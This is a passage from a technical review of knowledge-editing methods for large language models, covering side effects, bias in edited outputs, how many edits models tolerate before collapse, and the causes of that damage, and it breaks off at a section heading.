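Two edits can also leave a model with contradictory facts. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made pairs of edits in which the later one should cancel the earlier one. For example, they changed Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, then changed Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After the second edit, the model should no longer give Jacques as Marie's husband. On GPT-J, fine-tuning cut the probability of the outdated statement by 97% and MEND cut it by 61%, while ROME and MEMIT left it practically unchanged. ROME and MEMIT tie each update to the subject of the sentence, so the first edit changed only the model's output about Marie and the second only its output about Jacques.

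A variant of the test linked the two edits through a fact that should have stayed the same. Li and colleagues changed the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, then changed Shakespeare's language from French to German. Because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, the play should now be in German. The edits often damaged the linking fact itself. For GPT-J, the probability of such facts fell by 81% with ROME, 65% with MEMIT and 90% with fine-tuning. A developer who regularly updates related facts could produce such conflicts even if every edit was true.

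Li and colleagues also made facts false and then changed them back. They chose relations with several correct answers, such as the awards a person has won, and restored one of them. They then counted how many of the other correct answers had become less probable than in the original model. On GPT-J, MEMIT made 57% of them less probable when the false answer was close in meaning to the true ones and 72% when it was not. For fine-tuning, the figures were 96% and 97%. The measure counts any decrease, and random changes would lower about half of the probabilities, so 57% is weak evidence of damage, but the other figures are harder to dismiss. Writing several correct answers back at once brought MEMIT's rate below 4%, though in the harder case it lowered the success of the edits from nearly 100% to 80%.

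Writing the old fact back is therefore a poor way to undo an edit, and a developer would do better to keep a copy of the original weights. Fine-tuning can leave another kind of contradiction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that gave the new answer when generating text but accepted both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them.

### Which facts are most exposed

To find out what makes a fact vulnerable, researchers need a complete list of the facts the model has learned, which is impossible to get for a model trained on the web. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) therefore generated artificial facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. They trained small GPT-2-type models, with 6, 12 or 24 layers, on these facts until the models answered about 99% of questions correctly. They then edited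 single facts with ROME and checked all the others.

At least 99% of facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject kept their original answer, compared with only 17% to 57% of facts with the same subject, depending on the model. Deeper models lost more of these same-subject facts. In most of the models, the original answer usually remained more probable than the edit's new object, so many of the errors were some third answer. The edit had disturbed the model's knowledge of the subject in general, as the failed answers in RippleEdits also suggest.

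This would be expected of ROME, because its key represents the subject and not the relation. The relation-specificity scores suggest that ROME's safeguard does rather little to protect the other things the model says about a subject. Among facts about the same subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to change.

Edits also caused more damage when their subjects had more connections to other entities. The rank correlations were 0.82 to 0.94 in an artificial world where, as in real data, a few entities have very many connections and most have few. Part of this correlation may simply reflect the number of facts about each subject: if an edit harms facts about its own subject, it can harm more of them when there are more. Takahashi and colleagues also used entities with one-token names and fixed, three-token sentences, so the size of these effects in large models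 remains uncertain.

The popularity of the unedited facts matters too, at least with fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked 432,562 Wikipedia facts through the entities they share. They used LoRA to teach false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, to four recent Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They then tested facts up to five links away that the model had previously got right. In all four models, facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to turn wrong than facts with rarer answers. Similar names explained little of this, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs tested, although their failure rate was 64%.

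Across roughly 139,000 pairs, about 36% of the correct answers became wrong. General forgetting during fine-tuning may account for much of this, because the rate is so high and differs little between low and moderate name similarity. The scoring may also inflate the rate, since it requires an exact match with a known name for the answer, and fine-tuning can change how a model phrases things. The difference between popular and rare answers is more informative than the overall rate, but it comes from LoRA fine-tuning and may not hold for ROME or MEMIT.

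For locate-and-edit methods, the overlap between a model's internal representations of two facts is a good predictor of how much editing one will disturb the other. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of pairs of facts at the last token of the subject, in a single middle layer. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rank correlation between overlap and change in output was 0.80 to 0.88 across five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Some pairs combined facts from unrelated fields, such as politics and music. The researchers chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, which tends to raise a correlation, and a change in output does not necessarily make a right answer wrong. Still, developers can measure overlap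 without making an edit, so they could use it to decide which facts to test before releasing an edited model.

### Do the errors fall on particular groups of people?

An average over thousands of facts doesn't show whom the errors affect. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* is the main study of this question. Its dataset, Seesaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to facts about real people, with 734,620 short prompts for the model to complete and 27,010 prompts for longer text. Each edit changes one of five properties: field of work, native language, citizenship, gender or place of birth. The researchers applied three editors, constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, to GPT-J. They also applied MEMIT to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, using both the base version of each and the version trained for conversation.

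The study tests for side effects on other people, on other facts about the edited person, and on longer texts about that person. The evidence for bias differs a good deal between the three.

#### Other people

Suppose an edit changes the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test then asks about people whose native language really is English, such as Barack Obama. For each of them, the researchers subtracted the probability of the edit's old value from that of its new value:

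D = P(English) − P(Dutch)

They calculated D before and after the edit and took the difference, D(after) − D(before). If the model gave English 60% and Dutch 10% before the edit, and 55% and 15% after it, D would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. A negative change means the model has become less confident in the right answer. They then averaged the changes by race, region of origin and gender, using labels from Wikidata.

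A fall in the model's confidence is surprising here, because the edit pushes the model towards "English" and the people tested do speak English. Ordinary leakage would raise its confidence about them. Testing only people who already have the new value also hides the most common kind of error. When MEND changed one person's gender in GPT-J, the score for others who already had the new gender rose by about 0.9 in every racial group with data, probably because the model now assigned that gender to nearly everybody. It would then have been wrong about most people of the other gender, but the test did not include them.

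*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* concludes that edited models become less confident about Asian and African subjects in particular. Some of its results for GPT-J support this, and others point elsewhere:

| Edited property and editor | Black | East Asian | South Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
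| Native language, MEMIT | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Native language, fine-tuning | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Place of birth, MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | no data | −0.15 |

The best evidence of unequal harm comes from MEND edits of citizenship, after which the model's confidence fell by 0.28 for East Asia and 0.20 for Africa, but by only 0.02 for North America. However, MEMIT edits of the same property made the model more confident about every racial group except white people, and after MEMIT edits of native language, the largest regional fall was for Western Europe (−0.08). The citizenships in the dataset also include 77 European ones, six Asian and only two African, so the apparent racial differences in the MEND results may reflect only a handful of countries.

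For the other four models, the changes are mostly tiny. Mistral's conversational version did worst. Counting each combination of a group and a property as one case, the paper reports that the model's confidence fell in 25.7% of cases for region, 33% for race and 37.5% for gender. That is 22 of 73 cases in total, and nearly all of these falls were statistically significant. Twelve of the 73 cases had no test subjects, so the share is really 22 of 61, or 36%. It rises to about half if every decrease is counted, significant or not. Few of the falls exceeded 0.005, or half a percentage point. Such small changes, with nearly as many cases not falling as falling, do not establish a general loss of confidence about minorities. The gender cases that fell were also about men.

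The tables also contain an unresolved error. One shows that MEMIT's edits of gender and birthplace made GPT-J more confident about people from every region with data, while another shows falls in confidence of exactly the same size for the same edits. The second table agrees with the paper's statement that gender edits make models less confident about the genders of Black and Asian people, but the paper's figures for GPT-J by race show rises.

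#### Other facts about the edited person

The side effects on the same person are much larger. The researchers edited one property and then asked about another, counting an answer as correct if the true value was the most probable of all candidates. GPT-J's accuracy changed as follows:

| Edited property → tested property | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → field of work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
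| Place of birth → field of work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Citizenship → field of work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Field of work → citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

After MEMIT changed a scientist's gender, GPT-J named the right field of work for only 7% of the people tested, down from 24%. The starting accuracy was low, but guessing among the dataset's 219 fields would be right less than 1% of the time. Newer models started with higher accuracy, and most of them lost more. The same kind of edit lowered accuracy by 32 points in Llama 2 and by 31 and 33 points in the two Mistral models, but by only 6 points in the conversational version of Llama 2.

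*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* takes these results as evidence of strong gender and nationality biases. Takahashi and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that an edit can damage the model's other knowledge of the subject whichever fact is changed. ROME caused such damage even in an artificial world without gender or nationality. Seesaw-CF's own figures fit this explanation. Changing a birthplace did slightly more harm to Llama 2's knowledge of people's work than changing their gender did, a loss of 38 points compared with 32. Changing a field of work also made the models worse at naming citizenship.

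The published scores show only how often the model was right, so they can't decide between the two readings. Under the stereotype reading, changing a person's gender from male to female should shift the wrong answers towards particular fields, for example from physics to the arts, whereas under the other reading the wrong answers should scatter. Either way, the model misinforms its users about what the person works on, and the editing method has failed at specificity. Calling the errors bias would also require evidence that they shift towards stereotyped fields.

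#### Longer texts about the edited person

The most direct evidence of bias comes from human comparisons of text generated before and after editing. Three annotators based in the United States compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J generated before and after MEMIT edits. Fine-tuning often failed to make the edit, and MEND often left the text incoherent. The annotators scored each of seven flaws +1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference.

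After gender edits, the average score for sexism was +0.509, meaning that judgements that the later text was more sexist outnumbered the opposite judgements by 51 percentage points. After citizenship edits, xenophobia scored +0.172, unprompted mentions of religion +0.081, racism +0.059 and classism +0.051. All of these increases were statistically significant. Edits of field of work caused no significant increase in any flaw, which suggests that the increases depend partly on the subject matter of the edit and not only on damage to the weights.

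Some of the texts no longer described a person. After an edit that made the physicist Arthur Schawlow a woman, GPT-J began its description by calling him "a female cat". After another that made the French mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as a legal concept dating from the aftermath of the Holocaust. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* points out that a developer correcting a model's record of a transgender woman would have to make the same kind of edit as Schawlow's, which would expose her to such errors even though the new fact was true.

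However, the ratings do not show that the edit made the model more sexist. Most of the gender edits changed men into women, and the annotators' definition of sexism covered negative statements about women, stereotyped professions for women and too much attention to their family life. A text about a man is unlikely to contain any of these, so sexism that GPT-J already had can appear once the edit makes the text about a woman. The same applies to xenophobia, since most of the citizenship edits moved Europeans to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. One control would be to have the unedited model describe real women and real citizens of those countries. If those texts were equally biased, the edit would only have revealed existing bias. If the edited model also became more sexist about women who were not the subject of any edit, the edit would have changed the model's behaviour.

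The human sample was small (74 pairs for gender), but agreement was good, with all three annotators giving the same score for sexism in 79% of the pairs. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate about 59,000 pairs from GPT-J. Its ratings matched the annotators' in showing more xenophobia after MEMIT edits (+0.192), but showed hardly any change in sexism (+0.005). They also showed fewer mentions of religion and less classism, whereas the annotators had found more of both. The two sets of ratings cover different mixtures of edits and use somewhat different definitions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Xenophobia is the only flaw that increased markedly in both.

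### The missing replication

Seesaw-CF has two further limits. Its edits are false by design, since the researchers took facts from CounterFact and replaced true properties with invented ones. A model may respond quite differently to a true update, such as someone's change of citizenship, than to the false claim that a nineteenth-century Frenchman was stateless. The people in the seed data are also mostly white men, which limits the range of the edits, although the researchers chose more varied people for the short prompts.

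The models are also old, with GPT-J dating from 2021 and Llama 2 and the first Mistral model from 2023. No replication on a model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) cites the study but is about methods meant to reduce bias, not edits of ordinary facts. Later research on specificity, such as the work of Jeong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, uses newer models but does not break down the errors by the people they concern.

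Such a breakdown would need to account for how prominent each person is in the training data. ROME and MEMIT protect activation directions that are common in their Wikipedia sample better than rare ones, so facts about people with little coverage there should be at greater risk. Zhang and colleagues' results for fine-tuning instead suggest more damage to facts with popular answers. Since coverage differs between countries and between men and women, either effect could produce unequal errors without any stereotype in the model. Comparing equally well-known people from different groups, using true edits, would separate the effects of coverage from those of stereotypes.

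## How many edits can a model take before its general abilities fall?

Published estimates of how many edits a model can take before it gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or summarising, range from one to more than 20,000. Some of this spread reflects real differences between editing methods and between models, and the rest comes from how researchers chose the edits, grouped them and scored the results.

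### Slow decline, then sudden failure

Gu and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests. They applied four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN) to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and Llama 2. KN is an early method that looks for individual neurons tied to a fact and changes them. After writing in facts from ZsRE, they tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic word problems, dialogue, summarisation and judging sentiment. A single KN edit ruined LLaMA-1. ROME did less harm per edit, but scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, scores usually fell as the batch of edits grew.

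The decline can be gradual at first and then sudden. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. They edited these into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and tested the models on four language tasks about every ten edits. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, while the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its task scores fell. Then a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits and left it unable to do any of the tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample.

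Gupta and colleagues call the edit that triggers the failure a disabling edit. With ROME, the same edit also broke a fresh copy of the model when it was made first, so the failure did not depend on earlier edits. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. With MEMIT, also used to write one fact at a time, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. The edit that ended the MEMIT run did no such damage when made first, so the accumulated changes mattered in that case. GPT-J mostly kept its task scores under MEMIT, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before the sudden failure.

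### Single edits that wreck a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for disabling edits systematically. Running a set of benchmarks after each of thousands of edits would take too long, so they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/40 would have a perplexity of 40. Unedited Llama 2 scored 37 on a sample of English sentences, and Yang and colleagues counted anything above 1,000 as collapse.

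Single ROME edits from the CounterFact dataset, each made on a fresh copy of the model, caused collapse in 77 cases with GPT-2 XL, 85 with GPT-J and 21 with Llama 2, well under 1% of the dataset for each model. In the worst Llama 2 case, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell from 78% to 51%, about chance level. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 68% to 0.1%.

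Most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were about a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama 2, most were about names that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." Adding a true fact could also do harm. Writing "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk" into GPT-J with ROME left the model producing meaningless text.

The usual locality test can miss a loss of general abilities. After one ROME edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored near chance on PIQA, yet its locality score was perfect. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, the locality score was zero although perplexity and PIQA were practically unchanged. Each locality score is based on very few unrelated questions, and a broken model can still happen to complete a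 short prompt as it did before the edit.

Perplexity worked better. Yang and colleagues prepared 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and found that task scores fell as perplexity rose. Fifty sentences were enough for screening, so a developer could run the check after every edit and restore the previous weights if perplexity jumped. They recommend it only for detecting drastic changes. A model can lose a more demanding skill and still predict plain English well.

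### Counting edits on Llama 2

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed counts. The researchers wrote CounterFact facts, one after another, into each of several models. The table gives MMLU scores for the base version of Llama 2 (7B). PMET is another locate-and-edit method.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
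| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | no data | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | no data | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

A collapsed model can score below the 25% expected from guessing because it has to write out its answers and produces nothing usable. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

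MMLU scores are also slow to fall. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost less than two points on MMLU, but its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, had fallen from 14.4% to 9.9%, a loss of almost a third. After 50 ROME edits, it had lost 71% of its GSM8K score and 29% of its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that editing harms all abilities to about the same extent. Tests that need several correct steps in a row seem to show the damage first. For example, one GSM8K problem asks for a program's total downloads over three months, which is 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model still set out its working in clear sentences but arrived at 306, and after 50 ROME edits it answered 9.

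The limits also depend on the model. Llama 2's general abilities were almost unchanged through 1,000 PMET edits, but Mistral-7B scored zero on every test after 20, and GPT-2 XL after 50.

Li and colleagues' tables do not support their further conclusion that larger models withstand editing better. They tested this on Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. After ten ROME edits, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia fell from 26.2% to 2.6% on MMLU, while the 1-billion-parameter version stayed at 25.5%. Even this comparison is weak evidence, because all the Pythia models started near chance on MMLU and so had little measurable knowledge to lose. With MEMIT, no size showed a clear decline within 100 edits. The MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are identical to the fourth decimal place in every column, which looks like a copying error.

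The claim that chat-trained models decline more slowly has a similar problem. With ROME, the scores for the chat and base versions of Llama 2 are nearly identical, including 27.0% on MMLU after 50 edits and 0.07% after 100. Before editing, the chat model scored 20.3% on GSM8K and the base model 14.4%, but after one ROME edit both scored 15.3%. The most likely explanation is that both sets of results come from the base model. After 100 edits, the chat version of Mistral did better than the base version with ROME but worse with MEMIT.

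### The longest runs

These counts come from older models and mostly from editors designed for one edit or one batch. Editors built for long sequences of edits can make many more before general abilities fall, and researchers now test those abilities more often. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists preserving them as one of four criteria that designers of such editors typically consider.

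*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the most edits, writing up to two million facts into a model, and reports that accuracy on the edits stayed high. It tested general abilities on Llama 3 after 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tested up to 20,000 edits, using ZsRE facts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With the other editing methods it tested, scores on most of six general tasks fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. With its own method, which chooses different layers for different facts, most scores were close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits, and performance remained strong at 20,000.

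*EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 CounterFact edits, with the largest drop in recognising paraphrases. The method edits a separate table of vectors for short word sequences, so the result doesn't carry over to models without such a table. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 15,000 ZsRE edits on Llama 3, its method had 87% edit success and 98% locality, while AlphaEdit had 2% and zero. That comparison covers the edits, their paraphrases and unrelated facts, but not reasoning or other general tasks.

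In some long runs, earlier edits even help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two editors that continually adjust to the statistics of past edits. Edits in the second half of a long sequence worked better when the first half had been applied than when it had been left out, so each edit does not simply reduce the number of further edits such an editor can make.

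*UltraEdit* and *HiEdit* test general abilities with MMLU and language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where a model only has to choose between a few options. If arithmetic fails first, as it did in Llama 2, these tests could miss early damage. A model can also keep good general scores despite widespread changes to unrelated facts, as Jeong and colleagues found with UltraEdit.

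In other recent tests, models' abilities fell after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies how to write several facts about the same subject into a model, measured instruction following after up to 40 consecutive edits. With the paper's own editing method, the overall score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

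### Why the counts differ so much

Two studies of the same model can disagree completely. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also includes a run of 107 ordinary CounterFact edits on Llama 2, about as many as in one of Li and colleagues' runs. Both studies used the EasyEdit software. The table compares their results.

| Editor | MMLU after 100 edits (Li and colleagues) | Part of MMLU after 107 edits (Yang and colleagues) |
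|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 36.9% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 36.8% |
| MEMIT | 44.3% | 28.3% |
| MEND | 45.8% | 25.6% |

The editors rank in opposite order in the two studies, with ROME the most destructive in one and nearly harmless in the other. The difference in scoring makes it hard to see how large the disagreement is, because a collapsed model scores about 25% on Yang and colleagues' test, the same as guessing, but zero on Li and colleagues' test.

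#### Which facts, and in what order

The number of edits a model can take with ROME depends partly on chance, because a single disabling edit ends the run. If Yang and colleagues' 85 harmful edits for GPT-J came from all 21,919 records in CounterFact, about one fact in 258 is disabling. The chance that a random run of n edits avoids them all is then (1 − 1/258)ⁿ, or 68% for 100 edits and 2% for 1,000. This fits the range of 100 to 1,000 edits that Gupta and colleagues observed. Single runs, like those of Li and colleagues, therefore give a poor estimate of the typical limit.

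Luck probably doesn't explain the disagreement about Llama 2, however. Yang and colleagues removed the known harmful facts from their ordinary sample, but only 21 facts were harmful to Llama 2, so 100 random edits would include one only about one time in ten. The model in Li and colleagues' run was also failing by 50 edits.

The dataset also matters. When Yang and colleagues made ROME edits from ZsRE one at a time, none caused GPT-J to collapse. A weakness of ZsRE is that its edits are phrased as questions. Gupta and colleagues found that, after a successful ZsRE edit, the model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time when asked to complete a sentence instead.

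#### Batches and settings

A model given 20,000 edits may be updated far fewer times. Ma and colleagues wrote their 20,000 facts in 200 updates of 100 facts each. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work often wrote 8,000 facts as 400 batches of 20 or 80 batches of 100, whereas they wrote them one by one. When edited this way, Llama 3 retained only 16% of the ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit and none with MEMIT, although MEMIT had worked on GPT-J with 10,000 facts in a single batch.

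The best batch size depends on the editing method. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 facts into Llama 3 using different batch sizes. MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch, while FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, did best with one fact at a time. Neither method got above 30% edit success.

Each editor also has settings for which layers to change and how strongly, and Li and colleagues warn that these can greatly affect the edited model. The version of the code can matter too. *The Mirage of Model Editing* uses a corrected form of ROME because the original code computed its keys inconsistently, a fault relevant to why repeated edits do damage.

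#### Edits that did not take

Steady general abilities after editing are evidence that a model tolerates edits only if the edits succeeded. In one of Yang and colleagues' 2024 runs on harmful facts, MEMIT left GPT-2 XL's perplexity almost normal, but only 23 of the 107 edits had succeeded. Li and colleagues found that general ability scores stayed steady under MEND, but they did not report whether the edited facts were still in place, which makes the result hard to trust. Gupta and colleagues found that MEND made GPT-J forget earlier edits almost at once. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, after 1,000 MEND edits, the chat version of Llama 2 gave none of the new answers and answered none of the unrelated questions correctly. Li and colleagues' MEND scores may have stayed steady because the edits never accumulated in the model they tested.

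Lenient scoring has hidden many failed edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* measures this with QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 ordinary questions with real answers. The researchers edited models to answer questions they had previously got wrong, one edit at a time. Edit success averaged about 96% under the usual scoring, but six editors averaged 38.5% on the chat version of Llama 2 under the scoring normally used for question answering. Harder questions were not the main reason for the drop, since scores also fell on ZsRE and CounterFact when only the scoring changed.

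The usual scoring helps the edited model in four ways:

- It asks the question in the same words as the edit, with no instructions or other text around it.
- It feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along, a practice called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model sees "Wilhelm" before it has to produce "Conrad", even if it would have begun with another name.
- It cuts off the output at the length of the right answer.
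- It gives partial credit for matching some of the tokens.

Cutting off the model's output made the largest difference to edit success scores. One edit set "Mary Kom" as the answer to a question about the first woman nominated to India's upper house. When allowed to finish, the model wrote that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The usual scoring would have cut the output off after the name and counted the edit as a success. When Llama 3 was allowed to stop by itself, with no instructions in the prompt, ROME's edit success fell from 95% to 48% and FT-M's from 100% to 20%.

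*HiEdit* shows the same effect over a long sequence of edits. After 8,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 73% by the dataset's usual measure, but only 12% when the model's top choice had to match the new answer token by token. Wang and colleagues' own method scored 67% and 32% on the same two measures. The choice of measure alone can therefore cut an editor's apparent capacity by more than half.

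Under realistic scoring, few of the 1,000 QAEdit edits succeeded when applied one after another. FT-M achieved between 23% and 53% edit success across three models, while the other editors averaged about 3%. The paper's overall average of roughly 10% includes FT-M. The corrected ROME succeeded on 0.1% of edits in all three models. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, left every unrelated answer unchanged but gave the new answer to only about 2% of the edited questions.

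## Why do repeated edits damage a model, and do newer editors prevent it?

Repeated edits damage a model because their small side effects accumulate, the edited matrices grow out of proportion to the rest of the model, and the updates disturb parts of those matrices that general abilities depend on. A coding error in ROME made its results worse. Newer editors address each of these causes and can make many more edits than ROME before the model breaks down, but their designers aimed to preserve ordinary facts and language skills, not refusals.

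### Small leaks add up

An edit changes a layer's output for the edited key and also, usually very slightly, for other keys. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated output by 1% of its original length. If 1,000 such shifts all point the same way, they add up to 1,000 × 1%, or ten times the original length. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is about √1,000 × 1%, or 32% of the original length.

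Real shifts probably fall between these extremes. For n shifts of size ε, the total is about

ε √(n + n(n − 1)c)

where c is the average cosine between pairs of shifts (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). With c = 0.01, the total for 1,000 edits is 105%, so even a very slight tendency to agree more than triples the drift.

An experiment in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) supports the idea that direction matters more than size. Anand added random noise to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, matching the size and layers of an editor's 1,000 edits. The MMLU score hardly changed, from 62.75% to 62.50%. Real MEMIT edits lowered it to 60.50%. When Anand shuffled the targets, so that each subject received the new object of some other fact, MEMIT lowered it to 28.25%. Both MEMIT runs used the same number of edits, so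 the content of the edits made the difference, though mismatched targets may also have required larger updates.

### AlphaEdit's null space

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent side effects by restricting how an edit changes a layer's weights W. It starts from a matrix K₀ whose columns are keys sampled from Wikipedia. If the change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every sampled key is unchanged.

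To find such changes, the method computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions of the input space, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sample uses it. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero form the null space. Since eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. They put these directions into a matrix Û and form P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes from a vector everything outside them. The update is

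Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between the wanted and current outputs. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula is also designed not to disturb, and the identity matrix I keeps the update small. Liu and colleagues show that MEMIT becomes an editor of this kind as the weight on old knowledge goes to infinity.

After a single AlphaEdit edit, another key k′ receives the share k*ᵀPk′ / k*ᵀPk* of the change made at the edited key k*, which is ROME's share with P in place of C⁻¹. If k* is again (1, 1) and the sample uses the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all, P keeps only the second. The key (1, 0) then receives nothing and the key (0, 1) receives 100%. With ROME, when the first direction carried nine times the weight of the second, the shares were 10% and 90%. AlphaEdit thus protects common directions completely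 by confining all the leakage to rare ones.

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in batches of 100, with an edit success of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model's scores on six general tasks held up through 3,000 edits, while scores with the other editors were falling towards zero by 2,000. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys. In the 2,000-edit run, the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so many facts outside the sample changed.

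### A mismatch in ROME's code

Leaks that add up cannot explain disabling edits, the single ROME edits that wreck a fresh model. ROME's key for a subject is an average over several random openings. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code used this average in some places and, in others, a key kᵘ computed from the bare prompt. The code therefore calculated

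Δ = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵘ)

whereas the formula in the ROME paper has k* in both places where the code has kᵘ. With a single key, the denominator is always positive and rarely small. With two different keys it can come close to zero, and the update becomes enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured this in GPT-J. The denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse.

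For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does no harm. The mismatch matters for one-word subjects at the start of a prompt, which account for nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The first token of a text can't draw on any other token, and in these models its internal representation is quite different from those of later tokens. The bare key of such a subject is therefore very different from its averaged key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompts, the difference disappeared. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral insert a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The few facts whose editing harms Llama 2 remain unexplained.

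The remedy is to use the averaged key throughout. In GPT-J, this reduced the perplexity after the worst edit from 25,909 to 52, close to the unedited model's 49. However, only 31% of the formerly harmful edits to GPT-J and 5% of those to GPT-2 XL succeeded, because a prompt that begins with the subject still produces the odd first-token key. All of them succeeded when random text preceded the prompt, but most still failed when the question was reworded.

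Gupta and colleagues then wrote 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. With the corrected code, 97.9% of the edits were in place at the end, compared with 62.4% with the original code, and the sudden collapse did not occur. Some earlier comparisons, such as the MEMIT paper's run of 10,000 ROME edits, probably used the faulty code and so understated ROME's performance. But the corrected version scored only 59.5% on neighbouring subjects, compared with 50% for random choice. Its updates also grew larger during the run and the model's general abilities still declined, which Gupta and colleagues consider an inherent limitation of ROME.

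### Edited matrices grow

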